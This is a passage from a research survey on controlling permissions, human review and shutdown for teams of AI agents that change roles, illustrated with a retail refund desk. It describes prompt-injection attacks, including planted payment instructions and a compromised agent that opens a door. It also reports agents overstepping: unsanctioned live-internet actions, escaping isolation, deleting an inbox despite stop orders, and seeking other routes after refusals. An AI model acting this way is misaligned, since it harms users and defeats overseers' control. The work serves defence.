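A related method estimates how likely a system is to reach an unsafe state, but it needs a probability for each choice. A language model's probabilities change with the prompt, so an estimate made for ordinary customers could be far too low for a customer who is trying to deceive the agents.

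*SoK* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that agents with memory and tools can carry out any computation, so predicting whether one will take a sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem, and that nobody can quantify the risk in advance. This argument is about an agent's behaviour, whereas the 1976 theorem is about the spread of rights. It also goes too far, because a developer can rule out a particular action by a particular agent even though no method can predict every agent's behaviour. If an intake agent has no route to the payment tool, whether directly, through a helper or through another agent, it can't cause a payment, whatever it tries.

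## How far can technical limits on permissions contain the problem?

A harness can guarantee that no helper agent gets more permissions than the agent that started it. It can also refuse some combinations of actions that would each be harmless alone. Both limits hold even if an attacker controls the model, provided every action passes through the harness. But a harness only enforces limits that somebody has already set. When agents change roles partway through a job, the hard part is deciding who sets those limits and who may loosen them.

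### Passing on a narrower grant

Attenuation is the rule that an agent may narrow the permissions it passes on but may never widen them. *DelegateGuard*, a paper from October 2026, applies this old rule to teams of agents. It describes a reference monitor, a program outside the model that checks every action before the harness carries it out. The monitor stores each permission as a grant:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

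Here *h* is the agent that holds the grant and *p* is the purpose. *L* is the set of data labels the grant covers, such as "bank details". *O* is the set of operations, such as reading or paying, and *S* is the set of destinations where the holder may send data. The number *d* limits how many more times agents can pass the grant down, and *r* shows whether anyone has revoked it.

Suppose the retailer gives a refund agent permissions for one case, and the agent starts a helper to find out what happened to the parcel.

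| | Refund agent's grant | Helper's grant |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Purpose | refund | refund/trace-parcel |
| Data labels | orders, deliveries, bank details | orders, deliveries |
| Operations | read, write, pay, delegate | read, write |
| Destinations | case file, payment tool | case file |
| Remaining depth | 1 | 0 |

The monitor issues the helper's grant only if all these conditions hold:

- purpose(child) is the same as purpose(parent) or lies within it, as a folder lies within another;
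- labels(child) ⊆ labels(parent);
- operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent);
- destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent);
- depth(child) < depth(parent).

The parent's grant must also be active and have a depth above zero. When an agent later proposes an action, the monitor checks that the agent holds the grant it is using, that the action's purpose, operation, data labels and destination fall within that grant, and that nobody has revoked that grant or any grant above it. If any check fails, the monitor blocks the action.

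Suppose a false entry in the courier's records contains an instruction for the helper to send $150 to some account. The helper may well try, but the monitor will block the payment because the helper's grant includes neither the "pay" operation nor the payment tool. The helper also can't start another agent to make the payment, because its remaining depth is zero. Even with a greater depth, it could not pass on an operation it lacks.

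This holds for chains of any length, by induction. Call the first grant G₀ and the grants below it G₁, G₂ and so on. G₀ lies within itself. If Gₖ lies within G₀, then Gₖ₊₁ does too, because the monitor issues Gₖ₊₁ only if it lies within Gₖ. Every grant in the chain therefore lies within G₀, and so does every action, since the monitor allows an agent to act only within its own grant.

The proof holds for any model, provided that agents can't forge grants or bypass the monitor, for example through a network connection of their own. The bound applies to each chain rather than each agent, so an agent with grants from two separate chains can use both.

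### Revoking a grant

When someone revokes a grant, the monitor also revokes every grant below it. This matters because helpers often take work from a queue, and one may resume after its job has ended. In five tests of this situation, a plain list of permitted destinations allowed every late action, while the monitor blocked them all.

Role changes complicate revocation. If the orchestrator turns the refund agent into a reviewer while its helper is still tracing the parcel, the harness should revoke the refund grant. But that also stops the helper, and whoever takes over the case has to start a new helper. If the harness keeps the old grant until the helper finishes, the new reviewer can still pay refunds until then. The retailer might want to move the helper under another agent's grant, but the monitor can only create, narrow, revoke and check grants, not transfer them.

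Revocation also does not undo what has already happened. A helper that has read a customer's bank details still has them in its context, and a payment already sent is not reversed. The prototype has no expiry times, although developers could add them. Without one, the permission to read delivery records, intended for one hour, would remain until a person or program revoked it.

### What attenuation stopped in tests

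The main test in *DelegateGuard* used 90 runs of five office workflows, and 45 of those runs included a planted instruction to misuse data. Without the monitor, 38 of the 45 attacked runs leaked data. With it, 9 did. All 45 runs without an attack completed their task. The agents all used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model much weaker than current leading ones, but the monitor's decisions don't depend on the model. In one run, the agent tried to send the data again immediately after a refusal, and the monitor refused again.

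Most of that drop did not require attenuation. In a separate set of scripted runs, a fixed list of permitted destinations also cut the leak rate to 0.20. But the monitor blocked all ten attempts in which an agent acted after a cancellation or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination, while the list blocked none of them. The case for attenuation therefore rests more on delegation and revocation than on the overall drop in the leak rate.

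All nine remaining leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. The paper's Proposition 1 explains why no monitor of this type can prevent such leaks. Such a monitor checks the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but not the content or quantity of the data. When all those properties are the same, it cannot distinguish a harmless message from one containing a secret, so if it allows the first to go to a destination that outsiders can see, it must also allow the second.

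The refund desk has such a destination, because the refund agent has to write to customers. A misled agent could include another customer's address in its reply. Both customers' addresses have the label "orders", so the monitor would not distinguish this reply from an ordinary one.

Stopping this requires checking message content, which introduces its own errors. In a further test, a filter that blocked any message containing the sensitive data prevented every leak, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks because they required sending that data to someone. When the researchers instead treated all the legitimate destinations as internal, the monitor stopped every leak. Attenuation therefore works best for helpers whose results stay inside the team and worst for the agent that deals with the public.

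### Checks that remember earlier actions

To catch harmful series of permitted actions, Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives the monitor a record of what has already happened in the session. Each agent has a scope S = (R, A, D, X), which lists the resources, types of action and classes of data it may use, and the combinations of actions that it may not perform. When one agent delegates to another, the harness combines the parent's scope with the scope of the new agent's role:

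S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent gets only the resources, actions and data that both scopes allow, and it must obey the bans in both. A typical ban forbids reading a confidential document and sending a message outside the company in the same session. Once either has happened, the harness blocks the other.

Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can then produce a forbidden outcome if three conditions hold. For each forbidden outcome, the bans must include at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. The harness must process requests one at a time, because otherwise two agents could each perform half of a banned pair at once. The bans must also stay the same throughout the session. Under these conditions, once an agent has performed either action in a banned pair, the harness has it on record and refuses the other. Longer bans can cover sequences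 of three or more actions, such as reading a document, copying it to a shared file and sending that file.

A second theorem concerns budgets. Each agent in a chain starts with its parent's usage so far counted against its budget, and its limit can't be higher than its parent's, so the possible damage never grows from one agent to the next.

Suppose the retailer handling the three damaged lamps, at $180 each, caps refunds without review at $200 per claim. If a refund agent pays for the first lamp and delegates the second to a helper, the helper starts with $180 already spent and can pay only $20. But if the orchestrator starts three refund agents before any has paid, each starts with nothing spent. The theorem covers only a single chain of delegation, so it doesn't stop all three from paying. To prevent that, the harness has to count all three agents' payments against one shared account.

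In the strictest tests, Muruaga assumed that an attacker already controlled the model and inserted the harmful action right after the agent's first legitimate one. The 609 test cases came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

| Type of attack | Success without the checks | Success with them |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the case | 0% |
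| Deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing things, such as a scheduled payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |

On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the checks blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one banned pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. Blocking every attempt therefore depends on having a complete list, and Muruaga had written a list for each benchmark. The checks were much less effective against attacks that need only one permitted action, and 60.4% of those still succeeded.

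The checks also stopped legitimate work. Across 949 task-attack combinations, agents completed the user's task 13.9 percentage points less often with all checks enforced. The drop was 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the actions that required approval.

Role changes expose another gap, because the record lists the types of action taken during a session but not which agent took them. Suppose the retailer bans "propose" and "approve" in the same session to stop an agent from approving its own refund. If a customer's case is one session, the ban also stops a different agent from approving, and no large refund can go out. Starting a new session at each role change would clear the record and let an agent approve its own refund again. Muruaga confirmed that an attack split across two sessions gets through.

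### Checks on where a request came from

Budgets and banned pairs don't help when one agent misleads another into making a single permitted payment. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, address this confused-deputy problem with mandatory access control, in which central rules bind every agent regardless of what it or its neighbours ask for. Their system, SEAgent, labels each agent, tool and database with properties such as "unverified source" or "high sensitivity". As the agents work, it graphs which ones have passed information to which others and compares every new action with patterns in that graph.

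In the SEAgent paper's example, a user installs a web-search agent from an outside supplier. The agent's hidden instructions make it ask a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent is trustworthy and has permission to open the door, so an ordinary check would allow this. SEAgent blocks the action because an unverified agent is upstream of a sensitive tool, and it does so no matter how many agents are between them.

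No attack succeeded against SEAgent on InjecAgent or AgentDojo, while 39.1% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. But these benchmarks test single agents, and the evidence that SEAgent protects teams is the front-door case study. Ji and colleagues ran a benchmark with five to nine agents, but they switched off the rules and measured task success and running costs, so nobody knows how often the rules would block legitimate work in a team.

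One of SEAgent's four default rules forbids a consequential action if unfiltered text from outside has influenced it. This rule would block every refund at the refund desk, because every refund starts with a customer's message. The retailer could label customers' messages as trusted, but that would remove the protection. Ji and colleagues met a small version of this problem when SEAgent stopped an agent from recording health data after it had consulted Wikipedia. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. For the refund desk, it would be better to set the system to ask a person, though it would have to ask often.

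SEAgent's labels also stay fixed while the agents work, and it allows any action that matches no rule. If a role change creates a new route between agents, that route stays open unless an existing rule happens to cover it. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed what the user's task needs only when outside input prompts them to.

### Who writes the first grant

All these systems enforce whatever limits they receive. In *DelegateGuard*, a trusted program called an adapter writes the first grant, based on a template for the type of task. With a suitably narrow grant, the monitor stopped all 45 attacks in one test. When a single outside destination was added to the grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded, even though the monitor was still working correctly. A grant that was too narrow, with no permission to transmit data, blocked all 45 legitimate tasks.

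People can write the permission rules in advance. Such rules are predictable and open to inspection, but they can't cover requests that nobody foresaw. They also tend to be too coarse. For example, a rule that allows an agent to send money also allows it to send money to the wrong recipient, unless somebody has listed every legitimate one.

A language model could instead judge each action as it comes up. It can handle requests that nobody foresaw, but the same planted text that misleads the agent can mislead the judge, and the judge may give different answers to the same question. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code combine coarse rules with such judgements.

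MetaPermit, by contrast, has a language model answer five set questions about each proposed action, choosing from a short list of answers, and fixed rules turn those answers into a decision. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to return a $1,500 overpayment to Bob. The agent reads the list of transactions, where an attacker called Eve has left a note telling it to pay her instead.

| Question | Payment to Eve | Payment to Bob |
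| :- | :- | :- |
| Does the user want an action? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the goal clear? | Clear | Clear |
| How risky is the action? | High | High |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Directly | Directly |
| Do the details follow from the request? | No | Yes |
| Decision under the fixed rules | Deny | Allow |

The model uses only the user's request to answer the first two questions, so a planted note can't affect those answers. If an answer is missing or invalid, the rules deny the action. After a refusal, the agent gets an explanation and can try again, which is how Bob still gets the money.

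In 7,545 attacks on each of two open models, MetaPermit let no harmful action through. Without protection, 26.5% of the attacks on Qwen3-235B had succeeded. However, MetaPermit also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 62.4% to 50.1%, and open-ended tasks accounted for most of the loss. These tasks had long chains of steps, and some required the agent to follow instructions in outside text. Completion fell from 45% to 9% on shopping tasks and from 69% to 19% on software tasks. With CaMeL, an older defence that uses a plan made before the agent reads any outside text, the agent completed none of the open-ended tasks. Strict control therefore reduced completion most on tasks whose needs emerge along the way, which are the tasks for which teams would want runtime assignment.

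The fixed rules made decisions only somewhat more consistent. The researchers ran each of 50 permission requests 20 times. MetaPermit gave the same decision all 20 times for 42% of the requests, compared with 32% when the model decided directly. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same answers, but the model's answers varied between runs.

MetaPermit also treats the user's request as legitimate, and at the refund desk the user is a customer. If a customer asks for a refund on a parcel that did arrive, the request is clear and the payment would match it exactly. The five questions test whether an action follows from a request, not whether the person was entitled to make it, so the retailer would still need its own rules on who may have a refund.

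### Who may widen a grant

Attenuation prevents agents at the flexible refund desk from passing on permission to read the courier's delivery records, because no role at the desk includes them. Either the retailer must add those records to the first grant in every case, including the many that don't need them, or somebody outside the chain must issue a new grant when the need arises.

Attenuation also complicates role changes. An orchestrator can make one agent a payer and another a reviewer only if its own grant includes both paying and approving. It would then have every permission at the desk, which fits poorly with least privilege and separation of duties. The retailer can avoid this by letting the orchestrator request role changes and having the harness issue the grants from a fixed list. The orchestrator then needs no permission to pay or approve, but the safety of the desk depends on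 the rules for accepting its requests.

Muruaga describes a system called Progent, which uses a solver (a program that works out the logical consequences of rules) to compare each proposed policy with the old one. A narrower policy takes effect automatically, but somebody has to approve a wider one. This keeps an agent from loosening its own limits unnoticed, although the protection depends on how carefully the approver checks the change. SEAgent gives the user a riskier option. A user who gets a warning can permanently allow the pattern that triggered it, and this exception then takes priority over the original rule.

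*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes separate "meta-permissions" that determine which permissions an agent may grant to others, because an agent may be competent to use a tool without being able to judge whether another agent is. Such an agent would have to consult an outside verifier before delegating. The same separation could work in reverse at the refund desk, where the orchestrator could be allowed to assign the reviewer's role but not to approve anything itself.

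### Permissions that follow an agent's trustworthiness

An agent's reliability can change during a task even though its permissions don't. A refund agent that has just read a message full of hidden instructions is more likely to misuse the payment tool than it was a minute before. *SoK*, the 2025 survey of trust and authorization, therefore argues that permissions should depend on how far the system can trust the agent at that moment. It proposes to allow an action only if

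trust / risk ≥ θ

where θ is a safety threshold. Trust is a product of scores for such things as the source of the agent's information, the model's confidence and the reliability of the tool. Risk is the highest of three scores, for how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how far the damage could spread. If the ratio is high, the action goes ahead. If it is low, the system refuses, and in between it asks a person.

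In one of the survey's worked cases, hidden text in an advertisement tells a phone's agent to transfer money. The system steps in when trust divided by risk is below a threshold. The text comes from an unverified web page, so its trust score is only 0.027, and with a risk of 1.0 the ratio is far below the threshold of 1.5. But the survey chose these numbers, and if trust scores cannot exceed 1, as in the examples, the formula would stop the transfer regardless of trust. The ratio could never be higher than 1.0, so even a transfer that the user had explicitly requested would fail. The survey's other case has the same problem, because the risk is 0.9 and the threshold is 1.2, while the highest possible ratio is 1 / 0.9 = 1.11.

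The general idea may still be sound, but it needs measurements that nobody can yet make reliably. The survey lists two of them as open problems: tracing which inputs influenced a model's output, and measuring a model's confidence in a way that an attacker can't fake.

Tomašev and colleagues would use an agent's longer record to decide how much freedom it gets. Agents with a poor reputation would have caps on their transactions and closer oversight, while agents with a good one would work with little interference. Qualified agents would have standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to undo, but for high-stakes tasks an agent would get permission only when needed and only for as long as the task lasted. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell, the system would cancel its permissions all the way down the chain of delegation. Credentials would carry their own restrictions, such as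 read-only access to one folder, and each agent in the chain could add more.

Tomašev and colleagues propose these measures but report no tests of them. They acknowledge that an agent could build its reputation by accepting only easy tasks, and that a rival could damage that reputation with false complaints. Automatic revocation would make false complaints more harmful, since a single one could halt a whole chain of helpers.

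Reputation is also a weak guide when roles change. An intake agent may have written thousands of accurate case files without having decided a single refund, and a helper that started a second ago has no record. In one step, a planted instruction can mislead even an agent with a perfect record. When an agent takes on a new role, a low spending limit is probably a safer starting point than its reputation from the old one.

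### Permitted but not sanctioned

An agent can stay within all these limits and still do something that its principal never approved. For example, the finance director has banned refunds for recalled kettles, but until somebody adds that rule to the harness, an $80 refund for one falls within the agent's grant and budget, breaks no ban on combinations and matches the customer's request. The purpose field in a *DelegateGuard* grant doesn't help, because the monitor compares purpose names and can't tell whether an action serves a purpose.

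*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested AI agents by running a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of which affected people outside the test. The agents used access that their isolated environment already gave them, rather than breaking out of it. Bhushan contrasts this with an incident at OpenAI in which models defeated the controls meant to isolate them.

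The 8% comes from a cybersecurity challenge, which asks models to look for ways into systems, so it is not an estimate for office work such as handling refunds. Bhushan's account also does not discuss agents changing roles. But it mentions no attacker, so the case is a counterexample to Ji and colleagues' assumption that agents overstep only when outside input prompts them to.

Bhushan, who designs access systems for businesses, recommends narrowing permissions at every step of delegation and keeping proof of who authorised each action. Narrowing alone would not have prevented these actions if the first grant already included open access to the internet, because every action would have fallen within that grant. A short list of permitted addresses might have prevented them, and somebody could have written one for a self-contained test. Such a list is harder to write for a team that works out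 what it needs as it goes along.

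## Why is it hard for people to supervise and stop agents whose roles change?

Software limits can't determine whether the principal would approve a permitted action, so organisations also have people approve requests and stop agents when something goes wrong. When roles change, these people have more requests to judge, and each request depends on the work of several agents. Stopping the agents is also unreliable, because common frameworks let some actions go through after a person has cancelled the work. Most of the evidence is about people approving single actions by coding agents or personal assistants, and nobody seems to have measured how well people review changes of role.

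### Four reviewers for forty agents

Suppose the refund desk grows to 40 agents, each agent's role or permissions change three times an hour, and the retailer wants a person to approve every change. At two minutes per review, this takes

40 × 3 × 2 = 240 minutes of work per hour

If agents made 120 role-change requests an hour and each took two minutes to review, four people would have to review without a break, each making 240 decisions in an eight-hour shift. With only two reviewers, the backlog would grow by 60 requests an hour. By the end of the shift, 480 requests would be waiting, and reviewers would need another eight hours to reach a new one. A role change meant to help clear the morning queue would be approved too late to be useful.

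A desk with fixed roles has none of these requests, but at either desk people may still have to approve individual actions, such as very large refunds.

### How carefully people check

Four reviewers are enough only if they look closely at each request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" to describe people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

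Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the text of one permission request partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. An automated check, in which a model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers rejected only six of the commands that the check allowed.

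Fatigue explains part of this result. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer at the 40-agent desk would reach 50 requests in an hour and 40 minutes. But shorter shifts alone wouldn't make reviewers reliable, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Dedicated reviewers might do better than these testers, who were coding in a test environment and had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since the automated check is part of its product.

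People did better in a smaller study where unwanted actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action separately, a model reviewed the actions for a second group, and a third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

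The standing rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points fewer than those with the model. Most of the rules only postponed the decision, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Participants then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

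Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action let through about 40% of the unwanted ones, while testers in Anthropic's experiment let through 86% of the dangerous commands. One likely reason for the difference is that unwanted actions were common in Yan's study, making up more than a third of the total, while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command. Harmful role changes would probably be rare at a working refund desk too, so Anthropic's experiment is the closer guide.

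### Asking people less often

Many users turn off permission requests because there are so many. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' use of files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request contained too little information for an informed decision.

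A harness could also learn from past approvals which requests it no longer needs to show a reviewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, without trusting the agent any more. A harness that learned from those approvals could give the agent standing permission for actions that a reviewer approved only because they were tired.

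Organisations have dropped some approvals too. In October 2026 Illumio, which sells software for limiting which systems can connect to each other, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of them said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. An organisation could give this answer after dropping approval for a single kind of decision, so the finding is compatible with another survey, covered in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026), in which 77% of companies hesitated to let AI act without human approval.

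*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 26% of respondents to Illumio's survey were comfortable with AI granting or revoking access permissions unsupervised. This is the survey's closest figure to runtime assignment, but it measures comfort with the practice rather than its use, and the survey didn't ask about changes of role.

Illumio also found that 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The companies reported this themselves, and Illumio benefits if they conclude that they need tighter limits. But if the 49% is roughly right, many organisations that have stopped approving actions beforehand also can't fully check them afterwards.

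### Requests without their history

Even with a complete log of actions, a supervisor would not know whether to approve a role change. Suppose a supervisor at the refund desk receives this request: "Make refund agent 17 a reviewer, because the review queue is long." The information needed to judge it is in several places.

| What the supervisor needs to know | Where the information is |
| :- | :- |
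| Why the reviewers have fallen behind | The orchestrator's context |
| Whether agent 17 has proposed refunds that still need approval | The case files |
| Whether a customer's message has misled agent 17 | Agent 17's context |
| Whether agent 17 has helpers still at work | The harness's records |

If agent 17 proposed a $540 refund at 9:50, granting the request could let it approve its own proposal, even if the stated reason is true and the request looks sensible. Reid and colleagues note that when planning is divided among agents in this way, no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision.

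With fixed roles, the supervisor doesn't face this kind of request. People can study the whole arrangement before the desk opens, and the supervisor then knows each agent's job when judging its actions. But fixed roles don't show how an agent reached its decision. If an intake agent copies a customer's false claim into a case file as fact, a person checking the refund sees the same misleading file whether roles are fixed or changing.

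Some newer designs also remove a convenient time to check on sub-agents, which is when they return their work. According to *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), existing methods change a sub-agent's assignment only at that point. The paper's own system lets a sub-agent trigger changes to its goal and harness while it is still working. The team can adapt sooner, but a supervisor who looks only at finished work won't see these changes.

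*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that giving reviewers more information doesn't always help. If reading the agents' full histories took ten minutes per request instead of two, the 40-agent desk would need 20 reviewers. Reid and colleagues recommend searchable logs, a diagram of how information moves between agents, and a standard form for each hand-over that lists the task, sender, receiver and relevant context. They also suggest testing whether the records are clear enough by asking reviewers to reconstruct finished jobs, but they report no results from such tests.

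The harness could fill in much of the request form for a role change from its own records, which are more reliable than an agent's explanation because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it does. The request should also describe its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* observes that a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the file. "Make agent 17 a reviewer" similarly leaves out its effect, whereas "Let agent 17 approve large refunds, including one it proposed at 9:50" would give the supervisor a reason to refuse.

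People may also judge plans more carefully than single steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but 3% of individual permission requests. Some rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach, so the figures don't show that people are better at spotting danger in a plan. Still, a supervisor could approve a staffing plan for the morning that sets how many agents may have each role and which changes the harness must refuse. The harness could then accept changes within the plan without asking the supervisor.

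### Stopping work already under way

Telling an agent to stop may not work. Yan describes a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and continued when told to stop. A dependable stop has to be built into the harness, and even there it may be incomplete.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the approval, cancellation and time-out functions of six open-source frameworks, using small programs without a language model. Each simulated action added an entry to a log when it took effect, so Khan could see whether the action took effect before or after the stop.

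Five of the frameworks can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, another action scheduled alongside the one awaiting approval went ahead during the pause, and rejecting the request couldn't undo that other action. Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as an approval request went ahead during the pause, while none of the 694 due to run after that step did. The sixth framework, CrewAI, asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run.

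In all six frameworks, an action could still take effect after the software had reported the cancellation. Whether it did could depend on a technical detail that a supervisor would never see. In several of the Python frameworks, cancelling stopped a tool that the program could interrupt, but the same tool finished its work if it ran on a separate thread.

Time-outs varied more among the frameworks. In three of them, an action could take effect after the time-out. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and completed the action. OpenAI's framework rejected time limits on tools it couldn't interrupt, which at least makes the problem visible before the work starts.

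When Khan connected language models to unmodified frameworks, an action bypassed the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Those tasks allowed the models to request two actions at once. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the fault did not appear. It may therefore be uncommon in everyday use, although Khan didn't measure how often it happens in working systems.

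Khan's remedy is a reference monitor outside the framework that holds actions while a person is deciding and rejects them after a cancellation. It blocked every violation found in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change an agent made.

The same approach would help when the harness withdraws a permission. Reid and colleagues say that a change of permissions during a task must interrupt the agent. If the orchestrator turns a refund agent into a reviewer at 10:00, the harness should refuse new payments from that agent, cancel any that are queued, and check what happened to those already in progress. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness built for this kind of control, but even that harness offers cancellation only "where supported".

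Refusing an action may not end the attempt, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to finish the job after a refusal. The former refund agent, for example, might ask a colleague to make the payment instead.

### Stopping a whole team

If a supervisor notices strange role changes and shuts down the orchestrator, the sub-agents it started may be orphaned. They may still have their tasks and credentials, and can keep working with nothing directing them. Some harnesses deliberately keep agents running. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes one that keeps the main agent and its sub-agents running after the user's program disconnects, so closing the window doesn't stop them.

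The usual remedy is to pass the shutdown down the chain, so that stopping an agent also stops every agent it started, and every agent those started. Reid and colleagues treat this as a job for the orchestrator. It seems safer to give it to the harness, since the orchestrator may be the agent that has failed. The harness would need to do four things in order:

1. Prevent the team from starting new agents or actions, so that nothing new appears while the shutdown is in progress.
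2. Use its own record of which agent started which to send a stop signal to all of them.
3. Withdraw their credentials and check which running actions stopped and which finished.
4. Tell the supervisor about any agent that has not confirmed that it stopped.

The power to stop agents also needs limits, because an agent could misuse it. Under the default rule in *When Child Inherits* (2026), the main agent may terminate any agent, while other agents may terminate only those they started themselves. The paper also describes a system that broke this rule by letting one sub-agent terminate another at the same level.

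When roles change, the chain of which agent started which can be misleading, because it doesn't show whose work each agent is doing now. If a refund agent hands a case to a reviewer that the orchestrator started, shutting down the refund agent and the helpers it started won't stop the reviewer. To stop all work on the case, the harness also has to track which agents have it.

A time limit can stop an orphaned agent even if the shutdown signal never arrives. *AnovaX* (2026), a voice assistant made up of several agents, sets a time limit for each type of helper. A separate program checks twice a second and terminates any helper that has exceeded its limit.

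Suppose a refund agent with a one-hour limit starts at 9:00 and the orchestrator fails at 9:10. The agent can keep working for 50 minutes and, at one $200 refund a minute, pay out $10,000. A 15-minute limit would reduce this to $1,000 but interrupt more legitimate work. A helper's deadline must be no later than its parent's, or each new helper would get a fresh time limit. Khan's results also mean that an agent's last action might take effect after the harness has terminated the agent.

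Automatic limits matter because people can be slow to respond. In a survey of 600 security chiefs for the security company Trellix, detection and response took an average of 15 hours (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). In that time, the 40 agents at the refund desk would change roles or permissions 1,800 times in total.

A cap on the number of agents limits how many can be left running. The cap has to cover the whole team. If each agent may start three helpers and the chain may go four levels below the orchestrator, the total is

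3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 helpers

even though no agent started more than three. Reid and colleagues recommend limits for the whole platform on the number of sub-agents running at once and on their use of computing resources. A cap also makes supervision more manageable. At the rates assumed above, one person could review every role change in a team of ten agents.

### Which remedies have been tested

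To avoid overloading reviewers, Reid and colleagues recommend sorting requests by risk, limiting each reviewer's workload and planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. They give no trial results for these measures. The closest tests come from other work, and none involved role changes.

Sorting actions by risk has the most support. Software handles low-risk actions that are easy to undo, and people review the rest. Anthropic's automated check does something similar, and it caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned, so differences in their work may explain some of that gap. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent that was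 told to set up read-only billing access tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the check caught it.

Borderline cases are harder to sort. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model score the risk of 125 actions, most of them deliberately ambiguous or deceptive. To catch every dangerous action, the system had to send almost all the safe ones to a person too. Many role changes would be similarly borderline. For example, making an agent a reviewer is risky only if it has proposals awaiting approval. A fixed rule can settle that case by checking the harness's records. If fixed rules and automated checks could handle 90% of the desk's 120 hourly changes, the other 12 would take 24 minutes to review.

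Anthropic's system may go back to asking the user after it blocks an agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session. The most persistent problems can therefore reach a person late in a long session, when testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands.

To limit reviewers' workload, Reid and colleagues suggest that the system slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers when requests exceed a set number per person. Turan used a simulation to test a related idea, showing the reviewer only the riskiest actions. The simulated reviewer was perfect for a set number of reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the set number was 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through if the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% if it saw only the riskiest 64%.

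As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from assuming that people get worse as their workload grows. Anthropic's testers did get worse, but they started at only 17%. A workload limit might therefore keep reviewers from getting worse without making them good at the job. It would also slow down role changes, which would reduce the flexibility that the retailer wanted.

Anthropic's experiment also shows that planted errors can be a useful test, since the 97% approval rate alone didn't reveal how much danger people missed. But the experiment only measured the testers' performance and didn't improve it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also proposes planted errors, along with moving reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. The last condition would rule out a refund desk manager whose bonus depends on clearing the queue.

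A few planted errors aren't enough to show that a reviewer is reliable. A reviewer who misses a proportion *m* of errors has a (1 − *m*)⁵ chance of catching five in a row, which is still about 5% when *m* is 45%. Five catches in a row therefore can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a reviewer who misses nearly half of all errors. Ruling out a miss rate of 5% with that confidence takes 59 catches in a row. A planted role change would also need a convincing false history in several agents' records, or a careful reviewer could recognise it as a test.

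## Who is accountable when the agent that acted has since changed role?

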